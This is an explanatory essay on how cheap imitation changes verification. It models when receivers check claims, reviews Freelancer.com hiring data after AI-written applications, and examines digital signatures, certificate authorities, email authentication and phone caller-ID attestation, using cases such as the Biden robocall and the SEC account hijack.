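The actual share of impostors also tends toward this threshold. When the share is higher, receivers check more, so impostors gain less and some give up. When it is lower, receivers stop checking and the impostors come back. As long as receivers check some claims but not all, the share settles at d/(l(1−p)), which depends only on the burden of checking, the loss from being deceived and the quality of the check. What impostors gain or spend doesn't affect it. Oddly, this makes impersonation rarer when receivers have more to lose from it.

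Making imitation cheaper therefore leads to more checking, not to more successful fraud. Suppose being believed is worth 10 to an impostor and getting caught costs 10. Call these v and c, and let e be the cost of producing the imitation. Impostors are just indifferent about trying when the share of claims that receivers check is

$$g = \frac{v-e}{(1-p)(v+c)}$$

With p at 20%, receivers check 31% of claims when an imitation costs 5 and 62.5% when it is free. Impostors still make up 1.25% of claimants and receivers still lose an average of 1.25 per claim, but the share of fakes that succeed drops from 75% to 50%. The burden falls largely on genuine callers, who have to prove themselves twice as often.

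Receivers who decide case by case whether to check a claim also check less than they should for their own benefit. Fearon shows that a receiver who would otherwise check only some claims does better by committing to check all of them, provided the commitment takes no resources to set up. Impostors who would have risked an occasional check are deterred by a certain one. The commitment is hard to keep, because once the impostors have gone, every further check looks like a waste of time. A shop that sells alcohol can get round this by requiring clerks to ask every customer for identification, so that they don't have to decide whom to suspect. Software can likewise check every incoming message without anyone having to decide which ones look suspicious.

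### Fakes that survive the check

Checking becomes less worthwhile as fakes pass the check more often. With the same costs of 1 and 100, the share of false claims above which checking is worthwhile rises from 1.25% to 10% if a fake survives 90% of checks. If it survives 99%, the threshold is 100%, so checking isn't worthwhile even if every claim is false.

Free imitation also changes the incentives for impostors. Even when they know that every claim will be checked, they gain on average from impersonation if pv is greater than (1−p)c. With v and c both at 10, that happens when a fake has a better than even chance of surviving the check. Checking everybody then catches some impostors but doesn't deter any.

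The table follows 100 genuine senders and 100 would-be impostors, for whom imitation is free.

| Cost of a check | Chance a fake survives it | Share of fakes at which checking pays | Claims checked | Impostors who try | Fakes believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.25% | 62.5% | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | all | 100 | 90 |
| 1 | 99% | 100% | none | 100 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.005 |

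Imitation is equally easy in every row, but the number of fakes believed ranges from practically none to all of them. Listening carefully to a voice probably belongs near the middle of the table, since Lavan's listeners took 58% of voice clones for human. Designers of digital signatures aim for the last row by making signatures that software can check in a moment but that would take an impossible amount of computing to forge.

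Fearon also assumes that receivers know how good their checks are. Real receivers often don't, because a fake that gets past a check leaves no trace. Suppose an organisation's staff believe they catch 80% of impostors when they really catch 10%. If they estimate the number of attempts from the number they caught, their estimate will be an eighth of the true number. They will conclude that impersonation is rare and check less, when they should be looking for a better check. Fearon thinks such overconfidence is likely, and expects impostors to exploit it if they share information about what works.

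A further simplification matters more for speech. Fearon assumes that a check never rejects a genuine person. Players in Müller and Choong's listening game called 36% of real clips fake, so for human ears the assumption is far off. It is easy to relax. Let f be the chance that a genuine speaker fails the check, and m the cost of wrongly turning one away. Checking then pays when

$$x > \frac{d + fm}{l\,(1-p) + fm}$$

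In the same game, 29% of the fakes passed for real. With d at 1 and l at 100, the threshold would be 1.4% if we ignored false rejections. If m, the harm from rejecting a genuine message, is 20, the threshold rises to 10.5%. For a message such as an evacuation order, ignoring a real one might be as bad as obeying a fake, so m is 100 and the threshold is 35%. If fewer than 35% of such messages were fake, a receiver would do better to believe them all than to judge by ear as accurately as the players did.

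False rejections also change whom impersonation harms. In the original model, a check never harms an honest speaker. If checks sometimes reject honest speakers, impostors harm them just by being common enough to make checking worthwhile, even if nobody is fooled.

### What happened on Freelancer.com

These models are simplified, and real receivers may behave differently when a signal suddenly becomes easy to produce. The best field evidence comes from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and workers around the world compete for them. Each worker submits a price, called a bid, and a short written application. In April 2023 the site gave workers on some of its paid plans a button that wrote the application for them. Employers couldn't see who had used it.

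In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) examined about 2.7 million applications for 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to score how closely applications fitted the job, with questions such as whether the worker had clearly read the details. Before ChatGPT's release, scoring one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the bid by about $26, when the average bid was around $150. For jobs posted after late March 2024, the figure was about $15.

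The old signal was informative even though it took little effort. Workers spent an average of only about a minute and a half between opening a job post and applying. But the longer they spent, the better tailored the application tended to be, even when Galdin and Silbert compared applications by the same person. Workers who had spent longer were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Most applicants sent something closer to boilerplate, so a minute of attention was enough to distinguish an applicant.

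Applications written with the site's AI tool averaged 11.9 out of 18, compared with 5.2 for all applications before ChatGPT. Among these AI-written applications, those that took more time scored slightly lower. Across the whole market, the score no longer predicted whether the worker would do the job well. Scores varied more than before, so this was not because all applications had started to look the same.

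To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market before ChatGPT and then removed written applications from the model. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able workers tended to have higher costs, so they lost out when employers had little besides price to go on. These estimates are for a market where applications carry no information, whereas in the real market applications kept more than half of their dollar value.

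Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the months around the tool's launch, using 5.8 million applications in web programming and internet marketing. They measured tailoring by the overlap in important words between an application and the job post. After the launch, the link between tailoring and a callback (a private chat with the employer) weakened by 52%, while the link between callbacks and the site's reputation score, which summarises a worker's past jobs and reviews, strengthened by 22%. Employers seem to have relied less on tailoring once it became easy to produce, and more on reputation, which was still hard to build.

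Employers also discounted honest effort. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 70% for applications written with the tool, but also by 36% for those written without it. Some workers in the second group may have used ChatGPT on their own, so not all of their applications were necessarily unaided. Still, an employer who can't tell which letters took effort has to discount all of them. The link weakened by 51% among employers who had hired on the site before the launch, compared with 28.5% among newcomers, perhaps because the earlier employers knew what applications used to look like.

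Cui and colleagues found no visible change in the number of jobs employers filled, the number workers completed, or the winning bids. That is somewhat reassuring, given that wages fell by 5% in the simulation. It is weaker evidence about who got the work, because employers could fill the same number of jobs at the same price with less able workers. The data also stop about five months after the launch, and few labour markets give employers a ready-made record of every applicant's past work.

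These studies can show only a limited amount about impostors, because they concern ability rather than identity, and nobody in them pretended to be a different worker. Ability comes in degrees, and an able worker often finds a good application easier to write, which is why the letters were informative in the first place. Being a particular person gives no such general advantage. The mayor of Los Angeles, for example, has no great advantage over current software in producing recordings of herself. She can separate herself from impostors only with something that only she has, such as a key, a password or access to the city's website.

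The employers' reaction probably does carry over. Within weeks, they noticed that a signal had become easy to produce, and they gave it less weight for everyone. But the work histories they relied on instead depended on authentication they never had to think about. A worker's history is useful to an employer only because the site makes people log in, so a newcomer can't apply under a veteran's name. If impostors could take over accounts as easily as they can generate a cover letter, work histories would become useless too, for the reason Bacharach and Gambetta gave.

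### Fining the people behind a fake

Legal penalties make impersonation more expensive, however cheap the technology gets. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. A magician from New Orleans later told NBC News that a political consultant, Steve Kramer, had paid him $150 to make the recording, and Kramer admitted he was behind the calls. In September 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, fined him $6 million.

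The fine was for the false caller ID, not the voice. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of all criminal charges in 2025, including impersonating a candidate. Even so, a fine 40,000 times the price of the recording should deter most people in his line of work if they expect to have to pay it.

That expectation is the weak point. In Fearon's model, an impostor who fails a check pays c automatically. In reality, showing that a message is fake is one task and finding out who sent it is another. If investigators identify the sender of an exposed fake with probability r, and receivers check everything, the penalty deters an impostor with free imitation only when

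$$c > \frac{p\,v}{(1-p)\,r}$$

If being believed is still worth 10 to an impostor, fakes survive 20% of checks, and investigators always find the sender, a penalty of 2.5 is enough. If investigators find only 1 sender in 100, the penalty has to be above 250. If fakes also survive 90% of checks, it has to be above 9,000, which is 900 times what the impostor stood to gain. Large fines can make up for a modest chance of being found, but not for a chance of zero, and few people have assets worth hundreds of times what a fraud would bring them.

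Kramer was unusually easy to punish. He lived in the United States, had a business there and had hired a magician who was willing to talk to reporters. A fraud ring overseas or a foreign intelligence service has none of these vulnerabilities, and someone working alone with a voice cloner has no accomplice who could talk.

Governments can instead penalise the companies that impostors have to go through, since those are easy to find. Lingo Telecom, which carried the New Hampshire calls, agreed to pay $1 million to settle the regulator's case against it. A phone company that expects such penalties has a reason to find out who its customers are. It may also turn away genuine callers who look risky, because regulators are more likely to fine it for carrying a fake call than for refusing a real one.

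## What does a digital signature prove?

A digital signature is a number that a sender computes from a message and a secret key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key. Unlike a voice, it is still hard to forge. With small enough numbers, the whole process can be worked out on a sheet of paper.

### Signing a statement by hand

Suppose the mayor of a small town wants to prove that the sentence "The bridge is closed" comes from her.

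1. She makes a pair of keys. She picks two prime numbers, 11 and 17, and multiplies them to get 187. Her public key is 187 together with the number 3. Her secret key is 27, which she can work out because she knows the primes: 3 × 27 is 81, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 80, and 80 is the smallest number that both 10 and 16 (the primes minus one) divide into.
2. She reduces the sentence to a single number, called a hash. Her method is to add up the letters, counting A as 1 and Z as 26, which gives 164.
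3. She signs the hash. She raises 164 to the power of 27, divides by 187 and keeps the remainder, 131. That is the signature.
4. She publishes the sentence with 131 next to it.
5. A resident verifies it. He adds up the letters himself and gets 164. Then he cubes the signature, which gives 2,248,091, and divides by 187. The remainder is also 164, so the check passes.

In symbols, with h for the hash and s for the signature:

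$$s = h^{27} \bmod 187 \qquad\qquad s^{3} \bmod 187 = h$$

Now somebody changes "closed" to "open" and reposts the sentence with the same signature. The letters add up to 156, but the signature still gives 164, so the check fails. To pass off the new sentence, an impostor would need a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 156.

With numbers this small, forging a signature is easy. Anyone can factor 187 into 11 × 17 and work out the secret key. The hash is also too crude. "The bridge is OK again" also adds up to 164, so it would pass with the mayor's original signature. Real systems fix both problems. RSA, the method in this example, typically uses a public number more than 600 digits long, and no publicly known method can factor such a number in a practical time. A real hash function such as SHA-256 gives a number up to 78 digits long that changes completely if one letter of the text changes,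 and nobody knows how to find two texts with the same hash.

The mayor's phone can sign a message in a few thousandths of a second, while forging her signature would take more than a lifetime of computation. A perfect clone of her voice would not help the forger, because the check doesn't involve sound. Nearly every genuine signed statement passes the check and practically no forgery does. The ratio of those two pass rates, called the likelihood ratio, stays the same however good voice and video generators become.

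### If the mathematics weakens

Other kinds of progress could make signatures easier to forge. RSA depends on the difficulty of finding prime factors, and elliptic-curve signatures, which are shorter and very common on the web, depend on a different problem. A large quantum computer could solve both problems and so recover secret keys from public ones, but none exists yet. Google Chrome's *Moving Forward Together* warns that someone could use one to impersonate websites. An impostor could also forge old statements, for example by recovering a key from 2020, signing something new with it and dating it 2020.

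The US standards agency, NIST, has a replacement called ML-DSA. It relies on problems about high-dimensional grids of points, called lattices, that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently. The main drawback of such signatures is their size. According to Google, one can be over 20 times larger than those in common use. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that a 2026 executive order moved the US government's deadline for switching from 2035 to 2030.

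That may be too slow even without a quantum computer. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to speed up the switch, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect cryptography in use. Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that unreleased models at each company had discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that the internet relies on. According to both companies, the public faced no immediate danger and the flaws did not extend to NIST's post-quantum standards. Neither the companies nor the government have named the affected algorithms or said whether the discoveries weaken them or break them, as Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*.

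Outsiders have had to infer the rest. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded from the agency's wording that the common 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought, and that RSA might do as a stopgap. But the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. Tsai (2026) quotes his post in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

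Google then announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would reject websites whose certificates depend on an issuer's key of one such type, P-256. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, counted about 23% of unexpired web certificates as dependent on such a key, and Google's own certificate business had issued most of them. Google's willingness to create so much work for itself is probably the best public evidence that the problem is serious.

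The replacements have had scares too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a flaw in HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, writes that Claude found the flaw in about 60 hours, that experts had missed it in two years of review, and that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme. At the end of November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on ML-DSA itself, but it is purely theoretical because it would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe, according to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*.

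"Infeasible" therefore means infeasible with the best publicly known attack. But a principal whose signature algorithm fails can switch to another with some months or years of work, whereas a mayor can't replace a voice that has become easy to copy.

### What a valid signature leaves open

If the algorithm is sound and the check passes, the resident knows that someone with the secret key signed those exact words, but he does not yet know whether it was the mayor.

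eMudhra is a certificate authority, a body that vouches that a public key belongs to a named person, organisation or device. In October 2026 a researcher called Wayne discovered that its secret keys were exposed. To prove it, he used eight of them to sign the message "We have a problem here - Wayne", as *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) recounts. All eight signatures were mathematically valid, and anyone can still check them, but eMudhra had not written or approved the message.

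The resident also doesn't know whether the mayor signed willingly or whether the bridge is actually closed. But the signature makes it hard for the mayor to disown the statement if it turns out to be false.

Someone can also reuse a signed statement in a different context. If the mayor signed "The bridge is closed" during a flood in January, an impostor could repost it in June and the signature would still be valid. Someone in another town could attach it to a photograph of a different bridge. The mayor can prevent most of this by including the date, the place and the name of the bridge in the text she signs. Excerpts are harder to protect because the signature only verifies the whole statement, so a careful reader who sees one sentence quoted has to find the original.

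### Whose key is it?

An impostor can make a key pair, label it with the mayor's name and sign anything they like. Those signatures will all pass a check against that key. Listeners therefore need a way to tie the key to the person, and each of the usual ways gives the impostor something different to attack.

Websites mostly use certificate authorities, which sign short statements, called certificates, that a given key belongs to a given name. Usually a root authority, whose certificate comes with the browser, signs an intermediate authority's certificate, and the intermediate signs the website's. The great advantage of this system is that it works between complete strangers. But almost any authority in the browser's list can vouch for almost any site, so an impostor can target the most careless one. Markovic (2026), in *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone*,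 reports that recovering eMudhra's keys took less than a second and that whoever had them could impersonate any website. An impostor can also get a valid certificate for a lookalike address, because most web certificates show only that the applicant controls the address.

People can instead vouch for one another without involving a company. In a web of trust, which the email encryption program PGP popularised in the 1990s, users sign the keys of people they know, and a stranger looks for a chain of signatures leading to the principal. But if each person in a chain of four vouches correctly 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chain is right only 81% of the time. The impostor can also look for someone who signs keys as a courtesy, or invent a few dozen people who all vouch for each other.

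The simplest method is to remember the first key that appears under a name and raise an alarm if it changes. This shows only that today's speaker has the same key as last year's, but even someone who never gives their real name can build a reputation on that. An impostor has to reach the listener before the real speaker does, or present a new key and claim to have lost their phone. People do lose phones, so users of messaging apps, for instance, see many warnings with innocent causes and have good reason to stop reading them.

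An institution can also publish its key on a website whose address people already know, such as the city's. An impostor then has to break into the site, take over its domain name, or rely on readers to misremember the address. This method usually depends on certificate authorities as well, since the browser needs a certificate to confirm it has reached the right site.

Public logs make it harder to use a false key in secret. Certificate authorities enter web certificates in logs that anyone can search and nobody can quietly rewrite, so Hurst could count the affected ones. A log cannot show whether a certificate is legitimate, but it lets the mayor discover that somebody has obtained one for her site, if someone on her staff is looking. An impostor's best plan is to act before anyone notices, or to impersonate someone who never checks the logs.

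Using several methods together helps if one can fail without the others failing. An impostor would struggle to pass off a fake key as the city's if the real one has been on the city's website for three years, was printed in the local newspaper when it first appeared, and is saved on residents' phones. But if the newspaper copied the key from the website this morning, its copy adds almost no evidence that the key is real.

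### When somebody else can sign

An impostor who cannot forge a signature may be able to take control of the real key. Attackers did much the same in January 2024, when they hijacked the X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator.

At 4:11 pm on 9 January, the account falsely announced that the SEC had approved funds that hold bitcoin, a decision investors were waiting for. Staff posted a correction from SEC chair Gary Gensler's account at 4:26 and another from the hijacked account at 4:42, according to the SEC's (2024) timeline. The price of a bitcoin rose by more than $1,000 after the false post and fell by more than $2,000 after the correction, as the Department of Justice's *Alabama Man Sentenced to 14 Months* records.

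The attackers took over the SEC's X account by deceiving a phone company, and needed no access to the SEC's own systems. One of them, Eric Council, used a fake identity card he had printed to get the company to move the number linked to the account to a SIM card he controlled. The group could then use the number to reset the account's password. A second login step might have stopped them, but X had switched it off six months earlier at the request of SEC staff, who were having trouble logging in, and nobody had switched it back on.

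Readers could have checked the post against the SEC's website, though at least some traders evidently did not. The SEC publishes its decisions there first and uses social media only to repeat them, so the absence of a notice was good evidence that the post was fake. Judging the post by its content would not have helped much, because the SEC did approve the funds the next day, as Insurance Journal (2024) reported.

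If the SEC had signed its announcements with a key that never left its offices, an impostor could not have signed one just by taking control of a phone number. But this would have protected readers only if they, or their software, rejected unsigned posts. The SEC would also have needed a procedure for replacing a lost key, with stronger checks against impostors than the phone company had. Every signing system needs such a procedure because people lose keys, and impostors will try to use it.

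A signature that a thief makes with the owner's key is identical to the owner's, and so is one that the owner makes under threat. Special chips can sign messages without releasing the key, which makes the key much harder to copy, but a thief with the device and its PIN can still sign. An institution can also require any two of three officials to approve each statement. This protects it against one thief or one frightened official, but it causes some delay in an emergency.

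After a theft, the owner has to revoke the key, and everyone who checks signatures has to learn that it was revoked. With eMudhra, this happened quickly for most web users. According to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC on 17 October and had blocked the certificates in Firefox by 22:59. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) describes a similar block, which needed no browser update. Apple followed on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October. But many other programs never check revocation lists and would have kept accepting the stolen keys until they were updated.

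Expiry dates limit the damage when nobody hears that a certificate has been revoked. The maximum life of a web certificate dropped to 200 days in March 2026 and will drop to 47 by March 2029, according to the security firm Encryption Consulting.

Revoking a stolen key also casts doubt on everything its owner signed before the theft. The date in a statement does not remove that doubt, because a thief can type any date. An independent record of when each signed statement first appeared would remove it for statements that appeared before the theft. The record would also make it harder for a dishonest owner to disown an embarrassing statement by claiming that her key had been stolen, since it would show whether she reported the theft only after the statement had caused a scandal.

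### Signing the words in a video

An ordinary signature works badly for video because platforms compress files and broadcasters trim them, and any change to a signed file makes the signature check fail. *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) proposes a signature for still images that survives cropping but no other edit. In *WordSig*, Critch (2022) avoids this problem by signing the spoken words instead of the file.

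The speaker holds up a phone while talking. The phone first displays a QR code (a square barcode) containing the speaker's name and public key, then a new code for every two seconds of speech. Each new code contains the latest words as text and a signature for the words before them. A viewer's app reads the codes from the video, compares them with the displayed text and checks the signatures. It also stores the keys the viewer has accepted, and warns if a familiar name appears with a different key. Because the codes are part of the scene, any number of news crews can film them, and neither the crews nor the platforms have to do anything else.

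Critch meant the overlap between codes to stop editors from lifting words out of context, but the algorithm as printed does not do this because each signature covers only its own two seconds of words. Suppose a president says "It is not true that" in one segment, "we are at war" in the next, and continues speaking. An editor could delete the first segment and build new codes from the signatures already on screen, and the rest would pass verification. The final segment also has no signature, because its signature would have appeared in the next code. Both faults look easy to fix by making each signature also cover the previous one and ending with a signed closing code.

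The cryptography may be harder to update. WordSig uses a 256-bit elliptic curve, the kind that Valsorda suspects is weak. A signature 20 times larger would require a much denser code, which cameras would struggle to read.

Even a repaired WordSig would authenticate only words. In Critch's example, a police chief points at the man beside her and says, "This man is not a fugitive." An editor could replace him with a real fugitive, and her signature would remain valid. To prevent this, she would have to name the man beside her. Critch adds that the method doesn't protect viewers who accept an unfamiliar key for no reason, who see a code and don't scan it, or who have installed a fake scanning app.

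A signature would not have helped Karen Bass disown her clip either. As Critch acknowledges, a forger who invents a shameful private remark will not show the victim holding up a code. He hopes audiences will come to distrust an unsigned announcement about something like war, as they would an unsigned contract. That seems achievable for a head of state who makes a few such announcements a year. Signing all the speech people put online would be a far bigger undertaking, and *Beyond the Voice* (2025) notes that somebody would have to issue identities on a huge scale and enforce their use. Even then, anything people said without knowing they were being recorded would be unsigned.

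## How has sender authentication worked for email, calls and texts?

Email providers and phone companies sign messages for many people every day, though few people have ever signed a statement with their own key. The receiving company checks the signature, usually before the recipient sees or hears anything. Singapore protects text messages by controlling who may send under which name, rather than by using signatures. All of these systems face impostors with money at stake, so their record shows how well authentication works in practice.

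### What email providers check

Email began with no check on senders, so anyone could put any address in the "From" line. Spammers used this to pose as banks, tax offices and friends. Three additions now deal with the problem. Suppose a city's staff have addresses that end in city.example.

- SPF (Sender Policy Framework): the city publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether the message came from one of them.
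- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail): the city's mail server signs each outgoing message, and the receiving server looks up the matching public key in the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses. The signature covers the text and most of the headers.
- DMARC: the city publishes an instruction for mail that fails these checks, which can be to deliver it anyway, treat it as spam or reject it. DMARC also requires the domain that passes to match the one in the "From" line. Otherwise an impostor could pass SPF and DKIM with a domain of their own and still display the city's.

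These checks certify the domain, the part of the address after the @ sign, not the person sending the message. That is quite informative for city.example, because the city decides who gets an account, but it means little for gmail.com, where anyone can open an account under the mayor's name.

DKIM is optional, and many genuine senders did not use it, so receivers could not safely reject unsigned mail. The large mail providers changed this by making authentication a condition of delivery. In 2022 Google began requiring some form of authentication on mail to Gmail addresses, and unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. From February 2024, Google and Yahoo required anyone sending their users 5,000 or more messages a day to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, according to EmailCloud's *Gmail and Yahoo Require Authentication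 for Bulk Senders*.

Senders reacted quickly to the new rules. Valimail, a company that sells email authentication, saw 2.5 million domains add authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of 2024. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* also cites Google's figures that the rules cut unauthenticated messages to Gmail users by 65%, and that 265 billion fewer were sent in 2024. Google stepped up enforcement in November 2025, and bulk mail that breaks the rules now risks permanent rejection, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

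These effects are large, but Google's figures count unauthenticated mail, not fraud. The count can fall because forgers give up, because legitimate senders set up DKIM, or because spammers set it up, and the figures do not separate these causes.

Bulk senders had to publish a DMARC policy, but Google accepted a policy of "none", meaning the sender requests no action from receivers when a message fails the check. A bank could meet that requirement and still have forged messages delivered in its name, unless the receiving server blocked them for some other reason.

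Even a strict DMARC policy protects only the exact domain. An impostor can register city-hall.example, set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC correctly, and write to residents from there. Every check passes because the message does come from that domain. An impostor can also break into a real account. Thieves stole years of messages from the Google account of John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. Anyone with that access can also send mail, which Google's servers will sign. Both methods produce authenticated messages, so a fall in unauthenticated mail is not evidence that either has become less common.

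### Leaked emails that their authors can't disown

DKIM lets people prove that an email is genuine years after it was sent, which its designers never intended. A mail server needs to check the signature only once, within minutes or hours of sending, but the signature stays in the mailbox. Anyone who later obtains the message and the old public key can check the signature again. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained this problem in *Ok Google* (Green, 2020).

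At first, the signatures on emails were too weak to reliably prove where a message came from. In 2012 the researcher Zachary Harris pointed out that Google was signing with 512-bit RSA keys, which he could crack in hours on rented computers, and he forged emails from the company's founders. Google moved to much longer keys, which stopped the forgeries but also made each signature lasting proof of an email's origin.

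Journalists and leakers soon used DKIM to authenticate emails. When WikiLeaks published Podesta's stolen emails in 2016, it displayed the result of the DKIM check next to each one. ProPublica authenticated emails from one of Donald Trump's lawyers the same way in 2017, and the Associated Press did so for another leak in 2018. Bloomberg News (2025) used cryptographic analysis, among other methods, on thousands of emails to and from the financier Jeffrey Epstein. It strongly authenticated a portion of them and found no meaningful evidence of fakery. It also found that some emails had been deleted, which the signatures on the rest could not have revealed.

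Green wants mail providers to undo this by replacing their signing keys every few weeks and publishing the old secret keys. Anyone could then forge a signed email from 2015, so a valid signature on one would no longer be evidence that it was real. New mail would be as safe as before, because only the provider would have the current key. In *DKIM*, diziet (2023) released a tool that replaces and publishes keys automatically for people who run their own mail servers.

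Publishing the key would not protect everybody. Before the key comes out, a hacker can still make emails provable by releasing them or by registering a dated fingerprint of each one with a public timestamping service. Green accepts this but thinks the main danger is old archives, since someone who breaks into an account today gets years of provable mail at once.

The more serious objection to Green's plan is that the public benefits from being able to authenticate politicians' leaked emails. Green replies that this ability also rewards people who steal private mail for blackmail, and that no customer asked for it. Both points are fair, but under his plan the public would lose a rare ability to authenticate a leak even when its source stays anonymous.

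One compromise would be for consumer mail services to publish their old keys while governments and large companies keep theirs secret. Some important leaks could then no longer be verified by their signatures, since Podesta's emails, for example, came from a Google account. Providers may not keep this choice, because anyone who broke their old RSA keys could also forge such emails.

### Three grades of phone call

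Caller ID has the same original weakness as email, because the caller's equipment can supply any number. This has honest uses, such as displaying a company's main number on calls from every desk. Displaying someone else's number to deceive people is called spoofing and is illegal in the United States.

In 2019 Congress told phone companies to adopt a signing system called STIR/SHAKEN, with a general deadline of 30 June 2021. The company that puts a customer's call onto the network attaches a signed token containing the company's name, the caller's number and one of three grades, called attestations.

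- A: the company knows its customer and has verified that the customer may use this number.
- B: the company knows its customer but has not verified the number.
- C: the company can vouch for neither, for example because the call arrived from abroad.

The company that delivers the call checks the signature and can use the grade to help decide whether to block the call or label it as spam. Even a correct A grade shows only that the caller has the right to use the number. In October 2025 the FCC, the US telecoms regulator, acknowledged that authentication often doesn't let people know who is calling.

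The signature travels in a data field that older, non-internet phone networks don't have. A call that crosses one of these networks loses its signature, even if the companies at both ends did everything correctly, according to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025). The FCC cited an estimate that as many as 57.2% of calls were arriving unsigned by early 2025. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that a record 54.8% of calls arrived signed that month. TransNexus sells call-authentication software, and its numbers come from the hundreds of phone companies that use it.

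The share of calls that are signed varies widely with carrier size. In 2025, 85% of calls between the largest US carriers were signed, compared with 17.5% of those between smaller carriers, according to the call-analysis firm TNS (2026). TNS (2025) had earlier reported that robocallers (people who make automated calls in bulk) were increasingly exploiting smaller carriers' older networks.

Because so many calls arrive unsigned, a phone company can't treat a missing signature as grounds for suspicion. At TransNexus' August rates, about 452 of every 1,000 calls arrive unsigned and 32 are robocalls. Even if every robocall were unsigned, blocking all unsigned calls would stop 420 other calls to catch those 32. A mail provider can refuse unauthenticated bulk mail because genuine senders can fix the problem, but a caller can't fix the old equipment on someone else's network that drops a call's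 signature.

### Why so many bad calls get an A

Signing more calls would not be enough, because the grades are unreliable. In TransNexus' data, robocalls made up 1.6% of calls graded A, 3.8% of those graded B and 7.8% of those graded C, compared with 3.2% of all calls. An A is therefore about twice as common among other calls as among robocalls, a likelihood ratio hardly better than people achieved when telling voice clones from real voices by ear.

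Some of these A grades are correct, since a robocaller can legally rent a number. But evidence in the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a later proposal with the same title, shows that many are false. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or a B. A phone company that gives a B isn't vouching for the number, so that figure doesn't show exactly how many grades were wrong.

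TNS has a cleaner test because it looked at calls from invalid numbers, which no customer has the right to use. In the first half of 2025, some of the largest carriers gave an A attestation to about 8% of these calls, and smaller carriers to 57%.

The New Hampshire robocalls that imitated Joe Biden also had the top grade. Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 of them without checking whether the caller had the right to use the displayed number, relying instead on its customer's assurance. The FCC concluded that the false grade made other phone companies less likely to block the calls or flag them as suspicious.

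The signer's incentives explain much of this. The company that grades a call also earns money by carrying it, and it can lose a customer by being strict. Numeracle, a firm that verifies callers' identities, told the FCC that, for this reason, such companies cannot be trusted to vet their own customers. Honest companies also sometimes struggle to grade calls, because a business may get its number from one provider and place calls through another, or buy its service from a reseller whose supplier does not know the business. Caution can then hurt genuine callers. Convo, which relays calls for deaf people by video, worries that its users' calls will get a C and that phone companies will block them or mark them as spam.

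Of the illegal calls analysed by the telecoms company ZipDX, 25 carriers accounted for 80% and 45 for 90%, while the FCC's database lists more than 10,000 providers. A phone company needs permission from an industry body, the STI-GA, to obtain signing certificates, so in principle the STI-GA can shut out the few dozen that abuse them. It removed many providers in 2025, but STI-GA (2026) attributes that year's removals and additions to FCC orders.

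In May 2026 the FCC proposed tighter vetting of companies that want to sign calls and of the companies that pass calls to them. It also proposed to specify what a company must verify before it gives a call an A. Fines alone have been a weak threat. The FCC and the attorney general collected no penalties under the robocall and spoofing law in 2024, and that December the FCC referred Steve Kramer's fine for the Biden calls to the Justice Department, as it does when someone doesn't pay.

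### Did spoofing fall?

The complaint figures in the table, which uses data from the FCC's *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2025), look encouraging at first sight. The last column compares spoofing complaints with complaints about sales calls to people on the Do Not Call list. No signature would prevent those sales calls.

| Year | Spoofed caller ID | Do Not Call violations | Spoofing complaints per 100 Do Not Call complaints |
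|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 53,763 | 92,043 | 58 |
| 2021 | 57,075 | 97,677 | 58 |
| 2022 | 39,744 | 70,753 | 56 |
| 2023 | 31,594 | 57,917 | 55 |
| 2024 | 29,180 | 73,028 | 40 |

Spoofing complaints fell by 49% between 2021, when signing became compulsory for most companies, and 2024. But until 2023, Do Not Call complaints fell almost as fast. Either unwanted calls of every kind were declining or people were becoming less willing to report them, and signatures alone can't have caused that. The FCC introduced several other measures in the same period, including a compulsory database of phone companies and rules on calls from abroad.

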